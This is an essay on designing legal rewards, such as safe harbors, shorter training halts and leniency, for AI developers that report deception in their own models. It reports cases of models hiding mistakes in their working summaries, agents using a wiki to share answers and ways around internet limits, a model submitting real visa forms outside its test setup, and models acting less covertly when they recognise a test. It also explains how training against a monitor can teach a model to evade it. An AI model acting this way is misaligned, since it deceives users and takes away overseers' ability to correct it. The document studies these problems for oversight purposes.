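A legislature that wants AI developers to look for deception in their own models has to decide what a developer must do to earn a reward. The Audit Policy's nine conditions are a useful starting point because each one blocks a way for a firm to claim leniency it has not earned. Some of them don't work for AI models, and existing AI proposals contain little detail on what should replace them.

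### What the AI proposals leave open

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should report safety information, including any evidence that a model can deceive people, to government, other developers and independent experts. They acknowledge that a report could expose a company to lawsuits, and that a legal duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. They suggest protecting participating companies with a safe harbor, which "could be modeled on existing safe harbors in environmental regulation and financial regulation".

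The proposal does not specify which environmental rule it refers to. This matters because Colorado's immunity lets a polluter keep the money it saved by not complying, while the Audit Policy generally does not. The proposal also leaves open when a developer must report and whether it must fix the problem before the protection applies. But some of its other ideas would be useful in a reward. Companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they report in good faith, and regulators could penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting.

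Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, do set conditions, but for outside auditors and researchers who test a company's AI systems. These people risk a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts if the company dislikes what they find. The proposal draws on cybersecurity, where many companies publish rules for outsiders who report flaws in their software, rather than on environmental law. It has four main principles:

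- The tester works in good faith under disclosed rules.
- The tester discloses findings responsibly, does not take or misuse sensitive information, and breaks no other law.
- The protection covers account suspensions as well as lawsuits.
- There is no "blanket immunity", so testers must be able to show afterwards that they met the conditions.

A developer that reports its own model gains nothing from this safe harbor. In a footnote, Brundage and colleagues say that any liability shield for developers would need to be scoped very carefully. They warn that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would give companies "something for nothing". They think the case for a shield is strongest when users knowingly misuse a model in ways the developer could not plausibly have prevented. Deception that arises in a developer's own training is very different from such misuse.

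The two proposals could still work together. A safe harbor like the one Kolt and colleagues suggest would give a developer a reason to report deception, and the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* would protect the outsiders who check whether the developer has fixed it.

### A draft based on the nine conditions

The draft in the table applies when a developer has evidence that a model may have misled the developer or a user, or got around one of the developer's controls. It covers getting around controls because staff often cannot tell at first whether a model deceived anyone. It assumes that the regulator can offer a reward, such as a lower penalty for a breach of the developer's safety framework.

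| EPA condition | Does it work for AI? | Draft condition |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | With changes | The developer found the behaviour through a testing or monitoring programme that it had already described to the regulator. It also reports how many tests it ran, including those that found nothing. |
| Voluntary discovery | No | None. A finding counts even if the law required the test. |
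| Prompt disclosure | With changes | The developer reports within 15 days of having reasonable grounds to suspect the behaviour, and before it trains the model to stop. |
| Independent discovery and disclosure | Yes | The developer reports before an outsider, a whistleblower or a regulator does. Testers it hired count as part of the company. |
| Correction and remediation | No | The developer keeps the original model and its training records, and lets outsiders test the repaired model on tests the developer has not seen. |
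| Preventing recurrence | With changes | The developer looks for the cause, strengthens its controls and repeats the tests on later models. |
| No repeat violations | No | A similar finding in a later model does not disqualify the developer, unless it broke a commitment it made after the earlier one. |
| Other violations excluded | With changes | There is no reward if the behaviour seriously harmed someone outside the company or the developer violated an order. Potential danger does not disqualify a finding. |
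| Cooperation | Yes | The developer gives the regulator and the outside testers the records and access they need, and does not hide or destroy evidence. |

The prompt-disclosure deadline matches California's, so that one report can satisfy both rules. A developer covered by New York's law would still have to meet its 72-hour deadline.

The draft needs to define clearly when those 15 days start. Automated monitors can flag many records, and most flags may be false alarms, so the period begins when a person at the company has reasonable grounds for suspicion. A company could abuse this by leaving serious flags unread, so the rule could treat a serious flag as known after 30 days, even if no one has looked at it. The rule would also have to require developers to keep the records, or a company could avoid the deadline by deleting them.

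Developers sometimes discover an event long after it happens. In October 2025, a model that OpenAI was testing uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source, according to The Indian Express. Financial Express reports that OpenAI discovered what appears to be the same case on 25 May 2026, about seven months later.

The draft must also say how much proof a developer needs. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) ran the Misalignment Bounty, a contest that rewarded clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 entries in five weeks and gave awards to nine. Some of the other entries may have been correct, and a rule with a similarly high standard might reject most of what developers report.

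Requiring a reproducible example would also exclude rare behaviour. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, one of OpenAI's published cases involved an unreleased model that added unrelated instructions to 27 of its own working summaries. OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare, and an outsider might run the model for weeks without seeing it repeated. A developer should therefore be able to file a report on reasonable suspicion, and qualify for the reward with a reproducible example or the original record of what the model did.

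Two of the EPA's exclusions would discourage the most important reports. California requires developers to report deception only if catastrophic risk rises materially. If a reward copied the EPA's exclusion for potential danger, developers could be denied it for many of the findings they must report, even when the model had never left the laboratory and had harmed nobody.

The ban on repeat violations fails because developers cannot yet prevent deception reliably and release new models often. A developer that reported deception in one model would probably find something similar in a later model within three years. After its first report, it would have little prospect of another reward and less reason to keep looking. The draft instead requires the developer to have done what it promised after the earlier finding. A company can still report the same kind of problem several times, but each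 time it has to show that it investigated the cause and carried out the agreed steps.

### Why "voluntary" stops working

The EPA requires that a violation be discovered voluntarily, which excludes violations found through legally required monitoring. Officials can usually tell what monitoring a plant's permit requires, but there is no similar way to separate an AI developer's required searches from its voluntary ones. An engineer who reads training records may simultaneously be checking whether the model is learning, looking for cheating and helping the company meet a legal duty.

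Once a law requires developers to report deception, a regulator could argue that it also requires them to look for it, since they cannot report what they have not found. Every discovery would then come from required monitoring, and none would earn the reward. A developer could answer that all its tests are voluntary because the law does not name any particular test. The condition that discoveries come from voluntary testing would then exclude nothing.

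The EPA's condition would also reward vague promises. Suppose one company promises in its safety framework, which California's law makes binding, to run 1,000 deception tests a month, and another promises only to monitor its models "as appropriate". Both run the same 1,000 tests and find the same problem. The first company gets no credit because it was legally required to run them, while the second can claim the full reward, so companies would soon learn to promise less.

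Dropping the condition means rewarding developers for some reports that the law already requires. A legislature can limit this by refusing to reduce the penalty for a late report. A developer that misses California's deadline would then still owe the full fine for reporting late, even if it later met every condition for relief from other penalties.

### Why a repair is hard to verify

Suppose a developer trains a model to write software, and the model produces 10,000 summaries of its own work. An automated monitor flags 200 in which the model hid a mistake. The developer trains the model to avoid whatever the monitor flagged. The monitor then flags only 20 of the next 10,000 summaries. This drop has at least two possible explanations.

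| | Summaries that hide a mistake | Share the monitor catches | Summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| After: the model hides fewer mistakes | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| After: the model hides as many, less visibly | 250 | 8% | 20 |

The developer sees only the last column. In the third row, the developer has made matters worse, because the model still misleads people and the monitor now misses most of the deception. The developer may be checking the repair with the same monitor it used to train the model, a problem that an inspector sampling a river does not have.

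OpenAI's figures for its own models illustrate this. Mediafax reports that the company's monitoring detected hidden mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15 percent of the summaries it checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent of those from the later GPT-6 Astra. These figures alone cannot show whether the rate fell to about an eighth because Astra hides much less or because the monitor catches a smaller share of what it hides.

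METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, raised the same concern after it examined GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how obvious the model's cheating was, since more serious problems would probably be visible too. But according to The Decoder, METR warned that if future models showed far fewer faults, it might worry more that they "have learned to evade detection".

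OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) summarises the company's experiments with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. The researchers studied "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. They built tests that gave models a chance to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information. They then trained models to read and reason about written principles against covert action before doing a task.

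The training cut covert actions to a small fraction of their earlier rate. It also worked on tests that differed from the training tasks, so it may have taught the models more than particular answers. But the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, and when the researchers varied this awareness, models acted covertly less often if they thought they were being evaluated. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

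Training against deception can still be useful, and a developer that finds a deceptive model should generally try it. But the EPA's 60-day certificate of correction would be a poor condition for a reward. A developer could honestly sign it after seeing the model pass, but neither the developer nor the regulator would know which row of the table applied.

### What to require instead

The first requirement is that the developer save a copy of the model on the day it finds the deception, along with the flagged records, the version of the monitor that flagged them and the model's training records. If training is still under way, each step changes the model, so waiting even a week could lose the version that misbehaved.

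Testers need the original model as well as the repaired one to find out whether a test works. Suppose outside testers write 500 new tasks and the repaired model deceives them in none. If the original deceived them in 60 of those tasks, that is good evidence that the repair worked. If the original also deceived them in none, the tasks failed to provoke the behaviour, and the repaired model's result is not evidence of a repair.

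Training records matter because a developer may not know what it trained the model to do. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community website Skool, reports OpenAI's disclosure that it accidentally graded the written reasoning of several GPT-5 models, against its own policy. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of deception, and grading it could in theory teach a model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI reportedly found no clear evidence of harm. An outsider would need the training records to check whether a developer made a similar mistake while repairing a model.

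Developers may object that a stored copy of a deceptive model could be stolen, but they can reduce the risk by keeping it offline and letting testers use it only on company premises. They can also prove that they kept the model without giving it to a regulator. Brundage and colleagues describe a cryptographic commitment, roughly a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to a file. A developer could include the fingerprint in its report, and testers could later confirm that they had received the same model.

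Companies are also increasingly expected to preserve evidence. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 call for them to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and strengthen controls before they restart a system (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A developer that followed these practices would already have much of what the draft requires.

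The second requirement is that the developer disclose the deception before retraining the model. Once the retrained model passes its tests, the developer has an easy reason to stay silent, because the problem appears to be gone. Early disclosure also gives outsiders time to write tests before the developer decides how to train, and to ask the developer to keep one monitor out of training for them to use as a check.

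Filing a report before the repair need not delay it much, because the developer does not need permission to proceed. Meanwhile, the developer can cut off the model's internet access, restrict its use or continue unrelated training. OpenAI's framework already allows the company to publish a case before fixing the problem, and filing a confidential report with a regulator is easier than publishing one.

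The third requirement is that outsiders test the repaired model on tasks the developer has never seen. The rarer the deception, the more tasks they need. Suppose the tasks provoke deception as often as ordinary training did, and the testers recognise every case. A model that deceives at GPT-5.6 Sol's detected rate of 2.15 percent would do so about 11 times in 500 tasks, so the testers would almost certainly notice. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.27 percent, the model would have about a one-in-four chance of completing all 500 without deceiving. The testers would then need about 1,100 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

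These figures are optimistic because a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. The tasks should therefore resemble the developer's ordinary work as closely as possible, and testers should retire them after use so that they do not end up in a later model's training data.

Outside testers also need independence. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. The tests focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment. Outside tests of whether a developer has removed deception would therefore require new work. The testers should be free to publish their conclusion without the company's approval, after removing trade secrets and details that could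 help an attacker.

Even good outside testers could not verify everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits, and at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company itself. The two upper levels are not yet feasible, partly because auditors cannot be sure a company has shown them everything relevant. A test result should apply only to the version of the model the outsiders tested, since further training could bring the model's deception back.

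A developer should not have to pass the outside test to earn any reward. If it had to, it would have a strong reason to train the model until the visible signs disappeared, and a company that honestly reported a failed repair would do worse than one that had hidden the problem from itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico would reduce the fine for a firm that investigated a violation but did not fix it, and their argument is stronger when nobody knows how to fix the problem reliably. The draft therefore rewards the developer for preserving evidence, reporting early and submitting to the test. If the model fails, the regulator can still restrict its use.

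### How recent cases would have fared

Several incidents from 2026 show how the draft would work. None of the developers could have claimed such a reward at the time, and OpenAI had not yet set itself a deadline for disclosing misalignment. The dates indicate how much companies would have to change to qualify.

| Case | Who disclosed it first? | Time from discovery to disclosure | Would it meet the deadline and independence conditions? |
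|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries | OpenAI | 69 days | No, unless OpenAI told a regulator earlier |
| German wiki posts | Outside researchers | Unknown, but at least several weeks | No |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | Probably less than three weeks | Possibly |
| False tip to police | Anthropic | 9 days | Yes |

During training, some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into their working summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. In one example from Mediafax, an agent could not find some historical data, proposed to invent plausible values and planned to tell the user only if asked. This is clearly deception. OpenAI discovered the behaviour on 9 July and published it on 16 September, 69 days later. It published five other cases the same day, 38 to 153 days after their discovery, according to dates listed by Financial Express. All six would have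 missed both the draft's deadline and the EPA's 21-day deadline.

OpenAI would probably meet the condition of systematic discovery, because it found the behaviour by monitoring summaries. The public accounts do not show whether it told any government agency before September, kept the version of the model that misbehaved, or retrained the model before disclosing the problem. Those facts would determine whether it met most of the remaining conditions.

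SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. The agents used it to share answers to timed research tasks and ways around the limits on their internet access. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages and published them on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

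The case would fail because outsiders reported it first. A wiki moderator had also noticed the posts in June and begun deleting them. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's own network began browsing the site the way a person would, and the agents stopped posting the next day. This suggests, but does not prove, that someone at OpenAI knew about the posts 75 days before the researchers published their findings. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It is unclear who visited the wiki in June and what they understood, so nobody outside the company can say when the 15 days would have begun.

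The wiki also shows why the draft covers more than deception. The agents may have misled OpenAI by presenting shared answers as their own work, but they more clearly got around its controls. OpenAI said it had treated misalignment largely as a research question, which is why the episode stayed outside its process for security incidents. If the deadline began only after developers decided whether a case counted as deception, they could spend weeks deciding.

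An unreleased Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice version of a government visa form. The practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The State Department received 20 incomplete applications and processed none of them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model was trying to mislead Anthropic, so a reward limited to deception would not apply. The draft would cover the case because the model went beyond the practice environment its developer had set.

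Anthropic found the incidents in late September, according to the White House statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, and told the government on 8 or 9 October. That is probably within the EPA's 21-day limit, but it meets the draft's 15-day limit only if Anthropic found the incidents on or after about 24 September. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) says the model sent 19 of the forms in August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* says August 2026. If the earlier date is right, the evidence was in Anthropic's records for about 13 months before Anthropic found it.

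Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing test transcripts, beginning in July with cybersecurity tests and then widening the search. The draft would reward this kind of systematic search. The company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An outsider could verify that step, much as an environmental inspector can verify that a drain has been sealed. The changes that Anthropic says it is making to its training would be harder to verify.

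The same disclosure covered a false tip about a homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The police say Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified them on 7 October, a delay they called "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it, so a deadline that begins with discovery would not have helped the police much. A limit on unread flags would have helped only if a monitor had flagged the tip, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether one did.

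The model falsely told the police that it recalled seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and did not intend to mislead anyone, but says its view may change. A rule that required proof of intent would leave this case unresolved. The draft requires only that the behaviour *may* have misled a developer or user or got around a control. It is unclear whether this case meets even that test, since the model misled a third party and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. A legislature that wanted to include such cases would need to add third parties to the definition.

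### Should the report be privileged?

A useful report on deception covers what the model did, when staff noticed, which safeguards failed and what the engineers think caused it. Hoefer points out that the same information would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. A legislature could make the report privileged, or leave it available but stop regulators from using it to set penalties.

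Aviation provides one argument for strong protection. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines, has NASA run its voluntary reporting system. People trust NASA with their reports because it does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity.

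AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous because few companies train the most capable models. Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may be able to identify a developer from the tests it describes. A legislature could still separate the body that receives reports from the one that imposes penalties. California already does this in part, though the office that receives the reports may share them with the attorney general.

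A full privilege would do more harm in AI than in environmental law, because outsiders cannot repeat a developer's tests without access to the model. It would also keep the results from anyone the model had injured. Privilege may have reduced pollution in some states, but the studies do not show that it led firms to audit or disclose more.

It is better to bar regulators from using the report to set penalties. For example, a developer that promised weekly reviews might find a rewritten log two months after the model produced it. If the developer reported the log on time and met the other conditions, the attorney general could not use the report, or evidence that officials found only because of it, to seek a fine for the missed reviews. If the rule did not cover that evidence, an official could read the report, ask for the review schedule and bring the same case a week later.

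The bar would have limits:

- The regulator could use the report to restrict the model or order safety measures.
- The attorney general could still seek a fine using evidence from an independent source, such as a whistleblower.
- The protection would end if the developer had lied in the report or left out something important.
- People whom the model had injured could still obtain the report through a court, and the logs and the original model would remain available as evidence.

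This bar seems to conflict with the lenders' rule that self-test results can help set a penalty, but the two suit different developers. The lenders' rule limits what a lender gains from secrecy, so it would suit developers that kept their results to themselves, and it would give them another reason to report. A developer that meets the draft's conditions has already handed over its findings.

The bar protects developers only from regulators, so some will still fear lawsuits from customers and investors, and their engineers may write less candidly. A legislature could protect the engineers' opinions about the cause while leaving the facts unprotected, as Colorado's privilege does on Norton's reading. That line is harder to draw for a model, since an engineer's explanation of why the model deceived people may be the most important thing another developer could learn from the report. It would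 make sense to add this protection only if developers' reports turned out too vague to use.

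## Sizing the reward when the penalty is a training halt

The draft conditions would protect a developer that reports deception from some fines, but a halt could cost it far more. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would fine large AI developers up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. If a halt cost a developer $500 million a month in delay and lost business, that would be more than $16 million a day. A legislature that wants developers to report deception therefore has to decide how much of the halt it can waive in return.

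### The part of a halt that protects the public

When the EPA waives a gravity-based penalty, it gives up money and some deterrence. A regulator that waived a halt would also leave a deceptive model in training or in use. The model is equally dangerous whether the developer or an outsider discovered the deception, so a developer's honesty cannot justify making the halt shorter than the time needed to deal with the deception.

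A legislature can divide a halt into a safety minimum and a penalty. The safety minimum is the time it takes to secure the evidence, look for the cause and let outsiders test the repaired model. Any time beyond that is the penalty, which the regulator can reduce for a developer that reports itself. If the law sets a six-month halt and the safety work takes three months, the regulator can waive at most three months.

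Some halts have no punitive part. Anthropic's (2026) framework for regulating the largest AI developers lists fines separately from bans on deploying further models. A ban would last until the developer corrected its violations, so the regulator could not shorten it as a reward without sacrificing safety. The reward would have to be something else, such as a lower fine.

### A worked example

Suppose a model in training has a 0.3 chance of being deceptive. A thorough search costs the developer $20 million and, for simplicity, always reveals any deception. If the developer does not search, outsiders have a 0.2 chance of finding any deception. Any finding leads to a six-month halt, which costs the developer $500 million a month, or $3 billion in total.

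A developer that does not search expects to lose 0.3 × 0.2 × $3 billion, or $180 million. One that searches and reports pays for the search and faces a halt whenever the model is deceptive, so it expects to lose $20 million + 0.3 × $3 billion, or $920 million.

| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Does not search | $180 million |
| Searches and reports, with a six-month halt | $920 million |
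| Searches and reports, with the halt cut to a three-month safety minimum | $470 million |

Even after the regulator has waived everything it safely can, searching costs the developer $290 million more than not searching. In the earlier example with fines, a full waiver made the audit worthwhile because only a cheap repair remained, but here the developer still faces a halt that costs $1.5 billion.

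The general condition is simple. Let d be the chance of deception, q the chance that outsiders find it, s the cost of searching and m the cost of a month's halt. Let H be the length of the halt in months if outsiders find the deception, and R its length if the developer reports. Searching and reporting is cheaper when s + dRm is less than dqHm, or when:

R < qH − s/(dm)

In the example, qH is 1.2 months and s/(dm) is about 0.13 months, so the halt after a report would have to be shorter than about 1.07 months, or 32 days. The cost of the search hardly matters, since the gap would shrink only from $290 million to $270 million if the government paid for all the tests.

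With the halt after a report fixed at three months, any one of these changes would close the gap:

- **More detection by outsiders.** Their chance of finding the deception would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.52.
- **A longer halt for developers that do not report.** If outsiders found the deception first, the halt would have to last about 15.7 months.
- **A payment.** The government would have to pay the developer about $967 million for each confirmed finding.

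A legislature could also combine smaller changes. A 0.35 chance of detection and a nine-month halt would be enough together.

The longer halt would have to apply to developers that never searched as well as to those that hid what they found. If it applied only to deliberate concealment, not searching would still cost $180 million, and searching would become riskier for a developer that might later want to stay silent. Developers might also doubt the threat of a 15.7-month halt, because a government that wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors might not stop a leading company for that long.

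The payment does less to encourage prevention than either of the other changes. With no reward, a deceptive model costs the developer $600 million on average, because the developer has a one-in-five chance of losing $3 billion. With the payment, the developer reports and loses $533 million, which is the $1.5 billion cost of a three-month halt minus the $967 million payment. With either of the other changes, it reports and loses the full $1.5 billion, so it has much more reason to avoid training a deceptive model.

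All these figures assume that the developer cannot hide what it finds. Suppose it could quietly retrain the model and reduce the outsiders' chance of discovery to 0.05. Searching and staying silent would then cost it $65 million, less than reporting or not searching at all. To make reporting cheaper than silence, the government would have to pay $1.35 billion per finding or threaten a five-year halt. It would probably be cheaper to protect employees who reveal concealed findings and punish developers that destroy evidence.

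### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is the developer's own gain from catching a dangerous model. A deceptive model might sabotage the company's research, or harm a customer and lead to a ruinous lawsuit. If missing a deceptive model carried a one-in-twenty chance of a $20 billion loss, catching it would be worth $1 billion, enough to close the gap without a payment. But the developer could get that gain by fixing the model without reporting the deception, so self-interest is more likely to make it search than report.

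The example also assumes that every month of a halt costs the same. A developer might lose little in the first month, when its staff can work on other projects, and much more in the sixth, when customers have moved to a rival. In that case, cutting the halt from six months to three would reduce the developer's losses by more than half. A halt at the end of a training run might also cost less than one in the middle.

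Real tests are sometimes wrong. If they wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest models as deceptive, and each false alarm led to a three-month halt, the expected cost of searching and reporting would rise from $470 million to about $523 million. A quick first check by outsiders could reduce that cost, because the halt could end as soon as they ruled out deception.

None of the figures come from a real company. A regulator would need its own estimate of how often outsiders find deception. It could not get one just by counting the incidents outsiders find, because nobody knows how many they miss.

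### When could the government order a halt?

The example assumes that every finding leads to a halt. California's law requires only a report, but the federal government has already used export controls to suspend models. Anthropic cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. LawAI, a think tank, wrote that the export-control order in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw public access entirely. When officials can impose halts ad hoc, a developer cannot know which findings will lead to one or how long it will last, so it is hard for the developer to estimate what it would lose by reporting.

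In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill with much clearer terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the levels in California's law (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several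 competing proposals.

Most deception that developers find in the laboratory would fall below this threshold, probably including the rewritten log. Suppose one finding in ten met it. Not searching would then cost the developer in the example $18 million, while searching and reporting would cost $65 million with a three-month halt. The gap would shrink from $290 million to $47 million. A high threshold therefore discourages searching much less, but it guarantees the public no pause for the other nine in ten findings.

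Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The draft allows a halt only through a court, which creates the same trade-off as its threshold: developers could predict the consequences of a report more accurately, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could halt a dangerous model.

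Under the June framework behind the draft, one ground for banning further deployments is a company's own finding, in its risk assessment, that its deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A developer that wrote a candid assessment could therefore trigger a ban, while one that wrote a milder assessment might avoid it if its outside evaluator agreed. Drafters should avoid creating this incentive to understate risk. The accounts of the draft bill also mention no shorter suspension for a developer that reports its own finding.

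### Five forms of reward

A shorter halt is the obvious reward, but the halt cannot be shorter than the safety minimum. The table is based on a three-month halt after a report and shows how large each further reward would have to be to close the $290 million gap.

| Reward | What would close the gap | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An even shorter halt | A halt of 32 days | It ends before the safety work is complete |
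| Faster re-testing | Safety work that takes 32 days | Testers may rush |
| Lower liability | Protection worth $4.8 billion, which the developer loses if outsiders find the deception first | People harmed by the model may get no compensation |
| Payment | $967 million per confirmed finding | The public pays a company that trained a deceptive model |
| A halt shared by all developers | A fall in the cost to the reporting developer from $500 million to $178 million a month | It stops developers whose models may be safe |

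Faster re-testing would shorten the safety minimum. Suppose that, of the three months, the tests take one and the other two are spent finding testers, negotiating terms and arranging access. If the government kept a qualified team ready, the developer could resume after one month without loss of safety. Developers caught by outsiders would still face a six-month halt. Anthropic's framework suggests government or pooled industry funding for outside evaluators, which could pay for such a team. Even if the team cost tens of millions of dollars a year and was often idle, it would be much cheaper than a $967 million payment.

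*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) offers the most detailed plan for using protection from liability as a reward. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. AI developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue them in tort (the law of compensation for harm) over harm that users caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body revoked its certificate.

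Ball argues that companies that provide basic technologies should not pay for everything people do with them. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, for example, and intelligence has even more possible uses than a phone line. He adds that juries award very different sums for similar harms and that only about half the money in tort cases reaches victims. The comparison with phone companies is imperfect because an AI developer can train its model to refuse some harmful requests. Anthropic takes the opposite position on state law, holding that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself give a developer immunity or a safe harbor.

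Ball's protection would not cover the model that rewrote its log. He deliberately leaves developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as one that escapes a test and defrauds people. The protection also rewards a developer for joining a private body, whether or not the developer finds misalignment. The body could tie the protection to looking for misalignment by requiring members to search for deception and report it.

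In the example, protection worth $290 million would be enough to make the developer search, if the body could tell whether it had searched. But after finding deception, the developer would do better to stay silent unless the protection was worth about $4.5 billion. Reporting would cost it $1.5 billion, while staying silent would carry a one-in-five chance of losing $3 billion and the protection. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection, for instance to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. That would leave more victims with a claim but make the protection less useful as a reward.

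He also wants to stop developers from choosing the most lenient private body. If a body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid careless bodies. But a body that realised it had overlooked deception might keep quiet to save its licence and protect the developers it certified, and the reward was supposed to prevent that kind of concealment.

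A shared halt would reduce the ground a reporting developer loses to its rivals. In the example, it would close the gap if competition accounted for almost two-thirds of the monthly cost and a developer caught by outsiders still had to stop alone. It makes most sense when developers use the same training method and that method caused the deception. Otherwise, it stops several companies because of a problem at one. The government would probably have to order the halt, since Ball notes that even sharing safety information directly may put AI companies at risk under antitrust law.

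### Rewarding the first to confess

Antitrust law offers a reward that makes firms compete to report cartels. A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide a market. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division introduced a leniency programme for cartel members in 1978 and substantially revised it in 1993, according to White & Case (2026). Under the revised terms, a company can escape government fines, and its executives can escape prison, even after an investigation has begun. But the amnesty is available only if the department has not already received the information from another source, which limits it to one firm per cartel, as *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* explains.

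Harrington distinguishes two reasons why a cartel member might confess. It may fear that the authorities will convict it anyway, or that another member will confess first. The second fear can lead a member to confess even when the authorities have little evidence.

The evidence for leniency is fairly good, though mixed. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) models how cartels respond to leniency and tests the model on every US cartel indictment and information (a formal charge without a grand jury) over 20 years. The results are consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence. *The Impact of a Corporate Leniency Program on Antitrust Enforcement and Cartelization* (Chang and Harrington, 2009) reports that Brenner found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 programme made collusion harder. Brenner's data ended in 2003, too early to capture the effects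 of an important revision in 2002.

Researchers cannot count undetected cartels, just as they cannot count undetected environmental violations, but changes over time in the number caught can help them judge whether leniency works. If leniency improves detection, the number caught should first rise as existing cartels come to light. If it also deters new cartels, the number should later fall, although it could also fall because cartels learned to hide better.

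Heavy use of a programme is weak evidence that it works. The European Commission granted full or partial leniency in 45 of the 50 cartel cases it decided from 1998 to 2007. Chang and Harrington show that cartels can become more common even when leniency is used this often. In their model, leniency cases take up officials' time, so the authority pursues other cases less aggressively. Fragile cartels no longer form, but stable ones face less risk and last longer. An AI regulator with a small staff could have the same problem if handling reports from candid developers left it no time to investigate the others.

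The race to confess among cartel members would not transfer well to AI. Each member knows the secret and can betray the others, but a developer that finds deception in its own model usually has no accomplice. Employees could fill that role if the law protected and rewarded them for reporting, which would make developers more afraid to conceal what they find. But employees cannot report deception that nobody has looked for, and the threat of being reported could even discourage developers from looking.

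A legislature also should not limit the reward to the first developer that reports a particular kind of deception. Officials have less need of a second confession once one cartel member has confessed, but if two AI models deceive people in the same way, the public needs to know about both.

### The Justice Department's three levels of credit

A company that reports other corporate crimes, such as bribery, can use a Justice Department policy that does not require it to report before other offenders. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) says the department issued the current version on 10 March 2026, although J.S. Held's article gives 23 March. The policy covers corporate criminal cases throughout the department except certain antitrust violations. It still applied in October, when the department's Fraud Division added a directive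 on fraud, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement*.

The policy has three levels:

- **No prosecution.** The company disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully and corrected the problem in time, with no aggravating circumstances such as especially serious misconduct or a recent record of it.
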